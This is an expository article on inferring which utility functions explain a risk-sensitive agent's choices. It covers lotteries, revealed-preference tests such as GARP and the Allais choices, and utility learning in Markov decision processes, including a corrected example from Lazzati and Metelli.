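# Inferring Which Utility Functions Fit the Choices of a Risk-Sensitive Agent

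## Rewards, returns and utility functions

In decision theory and economics, a utility function assigns a number to every outcome that a choice can lead to. An agent who follows expected utility theory multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the results for each option and takes the option with the highest total. Economists and decision theorists usually start with a utility function and work out what the agent will choose. In the inverse problem, an observer has a record of what an agent chose in situations involving chance and wants to know which utility functions would have led to exactly those choices, though there is rarely only one.

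The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* presents expected utility as a theory of how people should decide, and adds that classical economics often uses it to describe how they do decide. Inferring a utility function from behaviour relies on the descriptive reading, at least as a working assumption. The agent need not calculate expected utilities, as long as it chooses as if it did.

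The older version of the problem concerns single gambles, while a newer one, from machine learning, concerns agents that make a series of decisions, each of which affects their next options and rewards. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies the newer version but makes one large simplification by assuming that the observer already knows the reward for every step and has to infer only the agent's attitude to risk.

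### From one gamble to a sequence

A lottery is a list of possible prizes with a probability for each. Suppose an agent can choose between 50 euros for certain and a lottery that pays 150 euros or nothing on a coin toss. The lottery pays 75 euros on average, so an agent who cares only about the average chooses it. An agent who maximizes expected utility and whose utility for x euros is √x chooses the certain 50 euros, because √50 is about 7.07 and the lottery's expected utility is half of √150, or about 6.12.

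A Markov decision process (MDP) models a task that involves many such choices. It has states, actions, and transition probabilities, which are the probabilities of reaching each next state given the current state, action and step. Each step also gives a reward, and in the version used here, the task ends after a fixed number of steps, H.

Put the gamble inside a task of four steps. At the first step a coin sends the agent to one of two states. At the second, one of those states pays 1,000 euros and the other pays nothing, and both lead to the same counter. At the third, the agent chooses at the counter between a safe action and a risky one. At the fourth it collects: 50 euros after the safe action, or 150 euros or nothing, with even odds, after the risky one. (Lazzati and Metelli use the same amounts in an example of their own, and expect most people to look in their wallet before choosing.)

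A reward is the amount the agent receives in a single step. The return is the sum of the rewards over one whole run, so a lucky agent who plays safe has a return of 1,050 euros. A policy is a rule for selecting actions. It is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and step, so the rule it applies at the counter must be the same however the first coin fell. The return distribution of a policy gives the probability of each possible return when the agent follows that policy.

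| At the counter | Possible returns in euros | Expected return | Expected √return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 50 or 1,050 (½ each) | 550 | 19.74 |
| Always risky | 0, 150, 1,000 or 1,150 (¼ each) | 575 | 19.45 |
| Safe if the wallet is empty, risky if it holds 1,000 | 50 (½), 1,000 (¼), 1,150 (¼) | 562.50 | 19.92 |
| Risky if the wallet is empty, safe if it holds 1,000 | 0 (¼), 150 (¼), 1,050 (½) | 562.50 | 19.26 |

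Choosing a policy amounts to choosing a lottery over returns, which is how Lazzati and Metelli connect their model to the older theory. Their agent picks the policy with the highest value of E[U(r₁ + … + r_H)], where r₁ to r_H are the rewards, U is the utility function and E is the average over all random outcomes. The agent always takes the risky option if U(x) = x, and follows the policy in the third row of the table if U(x) = √x.

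### Curvature and attitude to risk

The square root is concave, so each further euro adds less utility than the one before. For any concave U, the expected utility of a gamble is at most the utility of its average prize. The agent is therefore risk-averse, meaning that it never prefers a gamble to getting the average prize for certain. With an empty wallet, the square-root agent would swap the 150-or-nothing toss for any sure sum above 37.50 euros, half of what the toss pays on average. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example with larger sums: most people would rather have a certain $900,000 than an even chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble is worth $100,000 more on average.

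A linear U makes the agent risk-neutral, so it maximises the expected return. A convex U, whose graph gets steeper as the return increases, makes it seek risk. If the safe payment rises to 80 euros, above the average of the toss, an agent with U(x) = x² still tosses the coin, because the toss has an expected utility of 11,250 (half of 150²) and the safe payment has a utility of 6,400 (80²).

The square-root agent gambles once it has 1,000 euros because it is only slightly risk-averse at that level of wealth. It would need about 73.70 euros for certain to give up the toss, and the safe action pays only 50. Economists call this pattern decreasing risk aversion. A utility function can also curve one way over small returns and the other way over large ones, so "risk-averse" is often too coarse a label for the whole function.

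### Fixing the scale

Replacing U with aU + b, where a is positive, changes every expected utility E to aE + b, so every comparison between lotteries stays the same. For example, an agent with utility √x would make the same choices if its utility were 2√x or √x + 7. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who derived expected utility from four axioms about preferences between lotteries, showed that no other change to U preserves every comparison. Abel and Ho (2026) write in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that two utility functions can mean the same thing when they refer to the same ordering of preferences.

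Lazzati and Metelli remove the leftover freedom by convention. They let each step pay between 0 and 1, so that the return lies between 0 and H, and they admit only utilities that are continuous and strictly increasing, with U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H. Any continuous, strictly increasing function V on that range fits after one rescaling:

U(G) = H · (V(G) − V(0)) / (V(H) − V(0)).

If the money in the example is counted in thousands of euros, H is 4 and the square root becomes U(G) = 2√G. No run of the task pays close to 4, but this doesn't matter because the endpoints only set the units. The plain logarithm is excluded because it falls to minus infinity at zero, but a shifted one such as ln(1 + G) qualifies once rescaled.

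After this, two different utilities represent different attitudes to risk. Suppose U₁(G) is smaller than U₂(G) at some return G. Then pH lies strictly between them for some probability p, and the two agents disagree about whether G for certain is better than a chance p of getting H and otherwise nothing. A given task may never offer that choice, and most of the difficulty of inference comes from tasks that do not.

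### Why a utility is not a reward

Part of the confusion comes from terminology. Economists who model sequential choice often call the per-step reward a utility, as Rawat and Rust (2026) do in their survey of the two fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The per-step reward is different from the utility function U, which is applied once, to the total of the rewards from all steps.

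Applying the utility to each step's reward before adding produces a different agent from applying it to the total. With a square root on every step, the agent at the counter always compares √50 with half of √150, however much is in the wallet, so it always chooses the safe option. Lazzati and Metelli distinguish their model on these grounds from one by Cao, Wu and Xu, which applies the utility to the reward at each stage.

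In the example, no step reward assigned to states and actions can replace U. Whatever the agent earned before reaching the counter is the same under both actions, so it cancels out when they are compared. So under any such reward, safe is better for both wallets, risky is better for both, or the two tie for both. But the square-root agent strictly prefers safe with one wallet and risky with the other. A step reward can reproduce those preferences only if the state is enlarged to include the money earned so far.

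Skalse and Abate study a related setting, where tasks never end and the agent multiplies later rewards by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. They prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions in the same order by return, then one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. So no step reward has a return equal to the logarithm of another reward's return, or to the exponential, power or quadratic transformations that economists use to model risk aversion.

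The words "all conceivable" matter because many of those sequences may be impossible in a given environment. If the states form a tree, so that each can be reached by only one route, the state already records the past and any transformation of the return becomes possible. Skalse and Abate reasonably give this exception little weight, because building the substitute reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that reward would not produce the same behaviour in a different one. They also concede that some step reward can always make a single chosen policy optimal if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, but the policy in the third row of the table does not meet both conditions.

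*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) contains a theorem, which Abel and Ho restate, that a step reward can represent preferences over policies if and only if those preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth called temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, the fifth allows an early step to shift or shrink the stakes of what follows, but not to reverse the agent's preferences about it. The square-root agent satisfies the first four axioms because it maximises expected utility, but it violates the fifth because receiving 1,000 euros early reverses its preference at the counter.

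### Without chance, no information

If the risky action paid 150 euros every time, the cautious agent, the neutral agent and the gambler would all take it. Lazzati and Metelli prove more generally that if transitions are deterministic, the policies that maximise expected utility are exactly the policies that maximise the return, whatever the utility function.

The proof takes two lines. Without chance, a deterministic policy leads to one run and one return. Because U is strictly increasing, the run with the highest return is also the run with the highest utility. (The word "strictly" is needed. A utility with a flat stretch would create ties between returns that the agent ought to tell apart.)

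Even a complete record of flawless behaviour in a deterministic task does not let an observer rule out any utility function. It confirms only that the agent prefers more to less, which the model already assumes. Choices must involve chance to be informative, but chance alone is not enough. If the risky action paid 60 or 150 euros and the safe one paid 50, the risky action would be better under every increasing utility function. The informative choices are those where one action has a worse bad outcome but a better good outcome than the other.

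### Three inference problems

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour, has a large literature. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy that maximises a given reward function. IRL starts instead from a policy, or demonstrations of one, and searches for a reward function that explains it. Rawat and Rust trace the field to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. They also describe what they believe is its largest published application, a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model improved the global quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

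The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls IRL ill-posed, since several rewards can induce the same optimal policy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. This problem is called partial identifiability, and it means that even perfect knowledge of the behaviour does not determine a single reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) holds that nobody will realistically eliminate the ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow domains. In *Recent Advancements in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli describes one response, which is to compute the whole set of rewards that explain the behaviour instead of picking one. The feasible utility set applies the same idea to utilities.

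Most IRL methods also assume that the agent is risk-neutral. When the square-root agent takes two different actions at one counter, such a method can explain them only as indifference or error. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) measures in simulation how assuming the wrong model of a teacher's choices affects learning. Artificial teachers compared actions with uncertain results for a robot among moving people. Some teachers judged by expected reward, and others followed cumulative prospect theory, a rival model in which people distort probabilities and treat gains and losses differently. The learner recovered better rewards when it assumed the model its teacher used. Because the teachers were synthetic, the experiment does not show which model fits people.

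Treating reward and utility separately, Lazzati and Metelli distinguish three problems. In the first, which they call utility learning, the observer knows the reward and infers the utility. In the second, the observer knows the utility and infers the reward, which is standard IRL when the utility is linear. In the third, the observer knows neither; this problem requires the fewest assumptions and is the hardest. They study utility learning, which is also the main subject here. It suits cases where the reward is easy to identify, such as money, and is a step towards inferring both reward and utility.

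Lazzati and Metelli see three uses for knowing an agent's utility function. An observer could predict what the agent would do in a new environment. A designer could build a system that imitates the agent, including its caution. Anyone could evaluate a course of action as the agent would, even one the agent has never tried.

Partial identifiability affects all three uses. Suppose the observer sees the policy in the third row of the table. With U(0) = 0 and money in euros, that policy is optimal exactly when U(50) is at least half of U(150) and U(1,050) is at most the average of U(1,000) and U(1,150). The square root satisfies both conditions, and so does ln(1 + x), which is much more risk-averse at low returns. But if each agent had an empty wallet and could take a sure 20 euros instead of the sure amount in the original choice, the square-root agent would toss the coin and the logarithmic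 agent would take the 20 euros.

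## What choices between lotteries reveal about a utility function

An observer who can offer the agent any lottery can remove that ambiguity by offering more of them. The simplest case is a choice between single gambles, and economists worked out what these choices imply long before anyone studied sequences of decisions.

### The standard gamble

The standard gamble measures the utility of one sum at a time. The observer fixes a worst and a best prize, here 0 and 150 euros, and sets U(0) = 0 and U(150) = 1, since the zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary. The observer then offers the person a choice between a sum in between, say 50 euros, for certain and a lottery that pays 150 euros with probability p and otherwise nothing. The expected utility of the lottery is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

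Suppose an agent chooses between a certain 50 and a lottery that pays 150 with probability p and nothing otherwise. The agent takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and the certain 50 when p is close to 0. At some p in between, the agent is indifferent, and if utility is scaled so that U(0) = 0 and U(150) = 1, then U(50) equals that p. The indifference point is one third for a risk-neutral agent, about 0.58 (√(50/150)) for an agent with square-root utility, and about 0.78 for an agent with utility ln(1 + x).

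The observer can find the indifference point by repeated halving, first offering p = ½, then ¼ or ¾ depending on the answer, and halving the remaining interval each time. Ten answers narrow U(50) to an interval about a thousandth wide, and repeating the procedure for other sums measures the whole curve to any desired precision. On Lazzati and Metelli's scale, where the highest return H has utility H, the measured value is pH, with p the probability at indifference. A designer can build the same comparison into a decision process.

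All this requires an observer who picks the questions and a person who answers carefully even when the two options are almost equally good. In those cases, the person has the least to lose by answering carelessly.

### Choices without indifference

Records of ordinary behaviour seldom contain a moment of exact indifference. They contain choices, in which the agent took a lottery c and left a lottery r. List the possible prizes from smallest to largest as x₀ to xₙ, and let cᵢ and rᵢ be the probabilities of prize xᵢ under the two lotteries. If the agent maximises expected utility, then

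c₀U(x₀) + … + cₙU(xₙ) ≥ r₀U(x₀) + … + rₙU(xₙ).

The observer knows the probabilities but not the values of U, so each choice adds one linear inequality on those values. On the scale above, choosing 50 euros for certain over an even chance of 150 means that U(50) is at least 0.5. Choosing the same gamble over a certain 20 euros means that U(20) is at most 0.5. The observer learns ranges rather than exact values, and each new choice either narrows the ranges or leaves them unchanged.

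Sometimes no utility function survives. To see when this happens, write dⱼ for the step from U(xⱼ₋₁) to U(xⱼ). The agent gains step dⱼ whenever the prize is xⱼ or better, so the expected utility of a lottery is U(x₀) plus the sum of the steps, each multiplied by the probability of winning at least xⱼ. For the k-th recorded choice, let aₖⱼ be the probability of winning at least xⱼ under the chosen lottery minus the same probability under the rejected one. A strictly increasing U that fits the record exists if and only if there are positive steps d₁ to dₙ with

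aₖ₁d₁ + … + aₖₙdₙ ≥ 0 for every choice k.

No U can fit the choices if there are non-negative weights wₖ, adding up to 1, for which the weighted sum of the aₖⱼ over k is at most zero for every prize j and below zero for at least one. If some U did fit, the expression in every inequality would be at least zero, and so would the weighted total of these expressions. But that total is also a sum of positive steps, each multiplied by a number that is zero or negative, with at least one negative, so it is below zero.

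The converse follows from a theorem of the alternative, which states that a system of linear inequalities either has a solution or has a weighted sum that contradicts itself. So if no weights produce a contradiction, suitable steps exist, and joining the resulting values of U with straight lines gives a continuous, strictly increasing function.

The weights can be read as probabilities. Suppose we draw one of the recorded choices at random, with probability wₖ for choice k, and play the lottery that the agent chose there. This gives a mixture of the chosen lotteries, and playing the rejected lottery instead gives a mixture of the rejected ones with the same weights. One lottery strictly first-order dominates another if its chance of paying at least x is at least as high for every x and higher for some x. So some strictly increasing U fits the record if and only if no mixture of the rejected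 lotteries strictly first-order dominates the mixture of the chosen ones with the same weights.

Suppose an agent takes 50 euros for certain over an even chance of 150, and later takes a 20% chance of 150 euros over a 50% chance of 50. Neither choice looks foolish. Give the first a weight of one third and the second two thirds. The mixture of chosen lotteries pays 150 euros with probability 4/30, 50 euros with probability 10/30 and nothing with probability 16/30. For the rejected lotteries the figures are 5/30, 10/30 and 15/30. The agent has given up a one-in-thirty chance of 150 euros and received nothing for it. (In terms of U, the first choice requires U(50) to be at least half of U(150) and the second requires it to be at most two fifths.)

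If the observer knows that some preferences were strict, the list of preferences also fails the test when the two mixtures are identical and a strict preference has positive weight. Peter Fishburn's *Separation theorems and expected utilities* (1975) gives a condition of this kind for finite lists of preferences between lotteries.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais presented two choices that many people make in a way that fails the test. In the usual textbook version, the prizes are nothing, 1 million and 5 million, and the typical person prefers A to B and D to C.

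| Lottery | 5 million | 1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B (rejected) | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| C (rejected) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| D (chosen) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Even mixture of A and D | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Even mixture of B and C | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The last two rows are the same, so no utility function fits both preferences if they are strict. The algebra gives the same result. With U(0) = 0, preferring A to B means 0.11 × U(1 million) is greater than 0.10 × U(5 million), and preferring D to C means it is smaller.

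This argument works only if the preferences are strict. If the observer takes each choice to mean only that the chosen lottery is "at least as good" as the other, then any utility function in which U(1 million) is exactly ten elevenths of U(5 million) fits. The person is then indifferent in both cases and happened to pick A and D. That explanation is implausible when many people give the same pair of answers, but two choices alone are not enough to rule it out.

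The two pairs differ only in the part with probability 0.89, which pays a million in A and B and nothing in C and D. The independence axiom, one of the four behind expected utility, requires that a part common to both options not affect which is better. An agent that has a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries and prefers more money to less can fail the mixture test only by violating independence, as Polisson, Quah and Renou explain in their *Online Appendix to Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*. Several later models drop the axiom to allow answers like Allais's.

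### Choices from a budget

A choice between two lotteries yields one inequality, so experimenters often use a task that yields more. The subject divides a budget between two assets. Each unit of the first pays one token if state 1 occurs, and each unit of the second pays one token if state 2 occurs. The bundle (2, 4), for instance, pays 2 tokens in state 1 and 4 in state 2. If the subject knows the probabilities of the states, each bundle is a lottery, and buying one means rejecting every other bundle the budget allows. There are infinitely many of those, so the mixture test does not apply directly.

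The oldest result for such data ignores probability. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases is consistent with maximising some increasing utility function of the whole bundle exactly when there are numbers φᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ, one of each per purchase, such that for all i and j

φⱼ ≤ φᵢ + λᵢ(Cᵢⱼ − Cᵢᵢ),

where Cᵢⱼ is the cost of bundle j at the prices of purchase i. Here φᵢ is the utility of bundle i and λᵢ is the utility of a little extra money at that purchase. An equivalent condition, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), forbids cycles. If someone buys A when B is affordable and B when C is affordable, they must not buy C when A is strictly cheaper.

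Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, uses Afriat's theorem to test from a radar's responses whether it is maximising a utility function. With N observations, the theorem's inequalities form a linear programme with 2N unknowns. He recommends estimating a set of utilities rather than a single best fit, because any increasing transformation of a solution is another solution. The theorem also shows that if any increasing utility fits purchases from linear budgets, a concave one does too, so such purchases cannot rule out a concave utility.

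Any single purchase passes Afriat's test, but one purchase can be enough to refute expected utility, which is a much stronger hypothesis. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, give the example of two equally likely states whose tokens cost 1 and 2. A subject spends 5 on one cheap token and two expensive ones. The reversed bundle, with two cheap tokens and one expensive one, is the same lottery but costs only 4, so the subject could have bought it and had 1 left over.

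#### Known probabilities and a concave utility

Now suppose U is concave and the observer knows the probabilities. The agent buys tokens for each state until probability times the slope of U equals λ times the price. So the slope of U at the amount bought is λρ, where ρ is the price divided by the probability. A square-root agent with 6 to spend, facing equally likely states and prices of 1 and 2, buys four tokens at price 1 and one at price 2. The observer learns from this that U is twice as steep at 1 as at 4.

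Slopes turn into bounds on utility. If the amount x was bought at one purchase and a larger amount y at another (or at the same one, in a different state), then concavity gives

λ_y ρ_y (y − x) ≤ U(y) − U(x) ≤ λ_x ρ_x (y − x).

Hal Varian derived inequalities of this form in 1983, and a 1988 paper of his implies that a single purchase is consistent with a concave expected utility exactly when the subject holds less of whatever has a higher ρ. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2014), in *Asset Demand Based Tests of Expected Utility Maximization*, trace this history and remove the awkward unknown λ that the inequalities include for every purchase.

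If purchase i contains a larger amount than purchase j, the slope is lower at the larger amount, so ρᵢ/ρⱼ must be less than λⱼ/λᵢ. If we multiply the largest such ratio at each link around any cycle of purchases, the λs in the bounds cancel, so the product must be less than 1. Kubler and colleagues prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient, and the observer can check it using only prices, probabilities and quantities.

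Their test also allows the probabilities to change from one purchase to the next. They construct an agent whose utility for money depends on the probabilities themselves. With three states at probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this agent behaves like an expected-utility maximiser. At 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15 it does too, but with a different U. No test that holds the probabilities fixed can detect this change in U.

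#### Unknown probabilities

In a real market, the observer seldom knows what probabilities the agent has in mind. *Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) keeps the assumption of concave utility and treats the agent's beliefs as unknown but fixed. Suppose a trader holds more of the asset that pays if it rains, although it costs twice as much as the one that pays if it is sunny. A risk-averse trader would do so only if they thought rain at least twice as likely as sun. If the same trader later holds more of the sun asset when it costs 1.5 times as much as the rain asset, they must think sun more likely than rain, so no single belief fits both purchases.

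The general axiom extends this to any number of purchases and states. It applies to pairs of amounts in which the first is larger, chosen so that each state and each purchase appears as often among the first amounts as among the second. Beliefs and λs then cancel, and the product of the price ratios must not exceed 1. A polynomial-time algorithm can check whether choices satisfy the axiom. Echenique and Saito also characterise a weaker theory in which the utility function may differ between states, so its axiom compares amounts only within the same state. The rain-and-sun trader passes this weaker test if one purchase contains more of both assets than the other, but fails if the second contains less of the rain asset and more of the sun asset, because the sun asset had become relatively more expensive.

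Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, finds that these tests share an inverse relation between prices and quantities. Unknown beliefs make that relation harder to refute, and a single purchase is no longer enough to refute it. The trader who made the first asset purchase might simply expect rain.

#### Dropping concavity

Assuming concavity simplifies these conditions, but it excludes every risk-seeking agent, and expected utility theory does not require it. Polisson and colleagues (*American Economic Review*, 2020) showed how to test expected utility without it. Their test uses a finite grid of all the bundles that can be made from zero and the amounts the subject ever bought in any state. Expected utility fits the purchases if and only if some increasing U on those amounts makes each purchase at least as good as every affordable grid bundle, and strictly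 better than those that leave money unspent.

The finite test is enough because an observer can extend U to all other amounts by rounding each one down to the nearest grid amount. Any affordable bundle then has the same utility as the grid bundle it rounds down to. That grid bundle is also affordable, so the test ensures that it is no better than the purchased bundle. The rounded function has flat stretches and jumps, so the last step of the proof is to replace it with a continuous, strictly increasing one.

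In the paper's worked example, a subject buys (2, 4), (6, 1) and (4, 3) from three budgets. The grid uses the amounts 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and six comparisons remain after discarding grid bundles that are worse in both states. If the states are equally likely, the utilities 0, 1, 4, 6, 8 and 9 satisfy all six. This utility function is steeper between 1 and 2 than between 0 and 1, so a test that required concavity would have excluded it.

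The same method can predict choices involving a new lottery, by adding its prizes to the grid and one more inequality to the list. Often the observed choices are consistent with either preference. For example, this subject's three budget choices don't determine whether they would prefer 3 tokens for certain to an even chance of 6 or nothing. Under the utilities above, the certain 3 tokens have the higher expected utility, 6 to 4.5. But the utilities 0, 1, 2, 2.5, 6 and 6.5 also satisfy all six comparisons, and under them the gamble does, 3.25 to 2.5.

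### How many people pass

Polisson and colleagues applied their test to three experiments. Choi and colleagues (2007) had 93 Berkeley students make 50 purchases each. For 47 students the two states were equally likely, and for the other 46 the probabilities were one third and two thirds. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2018) gave 22 budgets to 207 subjects, mostly students, in British Columbia. Choi and colleagues (2014) gave 25 budgets to 1,182 Dutch adults.

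Only 16 of the 93 Berkeley students satisfied GARP exactly over 50 purchases, and only two satisfied expected utility. To allow for small mistakes, economists use an efficiency threshold. At 0.90, a bundle counts as rejected only if it cost at most 90% of what the subject spent, which forgives mistakes that waste up to a tenth of the budget. The table gives the share of subjects who pass at that threshold. "Respects dominance" means that some utility function fits the choices and always ranks a first-order dominant lottery above the one it dominates.

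| Subjects | GARP | Respects dominance | Expected utility | Expected utility, concave U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, equal probabilities | 81% | 64% | 64% | 49% |
| Berkeley, unequal probabilities | 80% | 72% | 39% | 24% |
| British Columbia, equal probabilities | 94% | 82% | 82% | 73% |

Among the Dutch adults almost 60% passed GARP at 0.90, and around half of those were also consistent with expected utility.

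These rates come from a test that random purchases rarely pass. Polisson and colleagues generated random purchases that respect dominance at the 0.90 threshold, and expected utility fitted 13% of them with equal probabilities and effectively none with unequal ones. Still, the two Berkeley rows are a reason for caution about the high rates. Among subjects who respected dominance, everyone in the equal-probability group also passed expected utility, while nearly half of the unequal-probability group failed it. The groups are small and contain different people, but the unequal condition looks more demanding, and most of the data come from the equal-probability condition.

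Economists often assume constant relative risk aversion, which restricts U to the logarithm and power functions such as the square root. In the British Columbia data, this assumption cuts the pass rate for expected utility from 82% to 45%, according to the online appendix. Many people who look irrational under this assumption made choices that fit some other increasing U, which is a good reason to work with the whole set of compatible utilities.

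Each of these subjects saw the same probabilities throughout, so none faced the kind of change in probabilities that Allais used. Kubler, Selden and Wei, in *What Are Asset Demand Tests of Expected Utility Really Testing?*, point out more generally that budget tests and lottery tests concern preferences over different sets of options. Passing a budget test is therefore weaker evidence for the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms than it sounds.

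*Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) tests all the axioms of expected utility together, subject by subject. According to an earlier version of the paper, subjects divide a budget between three states, which separates expected utility from its alternatives much better than two states do. For the vast majority of subjects, departures from independence are small compared with departures from ordering or monotonicity. The usual alternatives to expected utility relax independence but keep the other two axioms, so switching to one of them would leave most of the inconsistency in these subjects' choices unexplained.

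## How an agent with a utility over total reward acts in a sequential task

The budget tests treat each purchase as a separate decision. In a Markov decision process, earlier rewards count towards the return, so the same two actions can be different gambles at different times.

The observed agent picks a policy that maximises E[U(r₁ + … + r_H)]. Lazzati and Metelli let it choose among all policies, including those that depend on the whole history of states and actions. The model is demanding because the agent must act as if it knew the transition probabilities, planned ahead to the last step and made no mistakes, although it may break ties in any way.

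### Why the reward already collected matters

Suppose the agent has collected a total reward of y so far and will receive a random amount R over the rest of the run. It judges its options by E[U(y + R)], so changing y moves the gamble to another part of the utility curve, where the curvature may be different. This is why the square-root agent gambles only when it has already collected a lot of reward. The curvature of other utility functions changes much more sharply.

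Lazzati and Metelli use one of these to show how much an agent can lose by ignoring the reward it has already collected. Their task has four steps, like the wallet example. A coin flip first gives the agent a reward of 1 or 0. Both outcomes lead to the same state, where the agent chooses between a sure 0.5 and a gamble that gives 1 or 0. Suppose the gamble has even odds and the agent's utilities are U(0) = 0, U(0.5) = 1.895, U(1) = 1.995, U(1.5) = 2.095, U(2) = 3.99 and U(4) = 4. An agent might have a utility like this if 0.5 pays the rent and 2 buys a car, with little worth buying in between.

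| Collected so far | Expected utility of the sure 0.5 | Expected utility of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | U(0.5) = 1.895 | ½U(0) + ½U(1) = 0.9975 |
| 1 | U(1.5) = 2.095 | ½U(1) + ½U(2) = 2.9925 |

A Markovian policy has to choose the same way in both rows. Always taking the sure 0.5 gives an expected utility of 1.995, the average of the middle column. Always gambling gives the average of the last column, which is also 1.995, so randomising between the two actions gives 1.995 too. But an agent that takes the sure 0.5 when it has collected nothing and gambles when it has collected 1 gets the average of 1.895 and 2.9925, or about 2.444.

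The gap is therefore about 0.449. Lazzati and Metelli state a gap of 0.5, but the proof in their 2025 preprint contains an error. It uses a constant x that serves as U(1) and, divided by 3.99, as the gamble's chance of winning. The proof defines x as the solution of

x − x²/3.99 − 0.1 = 1

and gives its value as about 2.6. The left side never exceeds 0.8975, so the equation has no real solution. At x = 2.6 the gap would be about 0.40. It is largest at x = 1.995, which gives the numbers in the table.

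The proposition is still true, because it requires only that some task have a gap of 0.5. One such task adds a fifth step with no reward, so that the utility scale runs up to 5, and sets U(0.5) = 2.2, U(1) = 2.4, U(1.5) = 2.6 and U(2) = 4.8. The expected utility is then 2.4 for every Markovian policy and 2.9 for the best policy.

These utilities are extreme. For the square-root agent in the wallet example, the best policy beats the best Markovian one by only about 0.011 on the scale from 0 to 4. A perfect maximiser switches actions even for a gain that small, so an observer would still see the difference, but a slightly careless agent might not switch.

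An agent can sometimes act optimally without remembering its winnings if it knows which step it is on. In another of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, the agent visits the same state twice, and each time takes either a sure 0.5 or a one-in-three chance of 1. Its utility jumps between 1 and 1.5, with U(0.5) = 0.15, U(1) = 0.2, U(1.5) = 1.8 and U(2) = 2. The agent does best by gambling exactly once. For example, taking the sure 0.5 on the first visit and gambling on the second gives an expected utility of 0.7. An agent that must apply the same rule on both visits gets at most 0.48, by gambling with probability 9/16 each time, or at most 0.31 if it cannot randomise. (The paper's proof has 0.3 in place of 0.7 and 0.21 in place of 0.48, because it takes a third of 1.8 to be 0.2, but the ranking is the same.) So an agent that acts differently on two visits to the same state need not have changed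 its attitude to risk.

### Adding the total to the state

The agent may use its whole history, but it needs only the current state, the step and the sum of its past rewards. Future states and rewards depend on the current state, the step and the agent's actions, and past rewards affect the final utility only through their sum. Two histories that lead to the same state at the same step with the same sum therefore leave the agent with the same problem.

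Bäuerle and Rieder (2014), in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, turn this observation into a method for finding the best policy, and credit the underlying idea to work by Kreps from 1977. They build a new decision process whose state is the pair (s, y), where s is the original state and y is the reward collected so far. This pair is the enlarged state. The new process pays nothing along the way and pays U(y) at the end. Because the utility is now an ordinary reward that arrives once, the agent can simply maximise its expected value, working backwards from the last step:

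V_{H+1}(s, y) = U(y)

V_h(s, y) = max over actions a of Σ_{s′} p_h(s′ | s, a) · V_{h+1}(s′, y + r_h(s, a)).

Here p_h(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, r_h(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s at step h, and V_h(s, y) is the highest expected utility the agent can reach from state s at step h after collecting reward y. Any action that attains the maximum is optimal. In the rent-and-car example, the two columns of the table are the values compared at step 3. The maximum is 1.895 for y = 0 and 2.9925 for y = 1, and averaging these over the first coin flip gives about 2.444.

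Bäuerle and Rieder assume that the state and action determine the reward. *Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Process and Learning under General Utility Functions* (Wu and Xu, 2023) proves a version of their result in which the reward can be random. In both versions, the best policy on enlarged states does at least as well as any policy that uses the full history.

U appears only in the first line of the recursion, so an observer can work out how an agent with a different utility would act by keeping the enlarged states and transitions, changing the terminal value and solving again. However, the observer can compute y only if they know the reward. Otherwise, as Lazzati and Metelli point out, the state would have to contain the entire sequence of past states and actions.

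Suppose an agent reaches the same state at the same step with 1,000 euros, sometimes from wages and sometimes from a lottery win. If it strictly prefers the safe action after the wages and the risky one after the win, no utility function over the return can explain its choices. But an agent whose choices depend on its total so far is not necessarily maximising expected utility. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the state and the total so far are also enough to optimise a large family of other objectives, which weight the quantiles of the return. These include conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes.

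### Keeping the number of totals small

The recursion needs a value for every total the agent could have reached. If every reward is 0 or 1, a run of 30 steps can end with only 31 different totals. But if the reward at step h is either 0 or 1/2^h, every sequence of rewards has a different sum, so 30 steps produce 2³⁰ possible totals, more than a billion. With S states and A actions, the number of possible totals over H steps can grow in proportion to (SA)^H.

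Wu and Xu deal with this by restricting the totals to a grid. As Lazzati and Metelli describe the procedure, each reward is rounded to the nearest multiple of a small width ε₀, such as 0.01. Sums of these multiples are also multiples of ε₀, so the totals need no further rounding. A 30-step task with ε₀ = 0.01 has at most 3,001 totals, however the rewards are arranged. The number of enlarged states at each step is at most about SH/ε₀, which grows linearly with H instead of exponentially.

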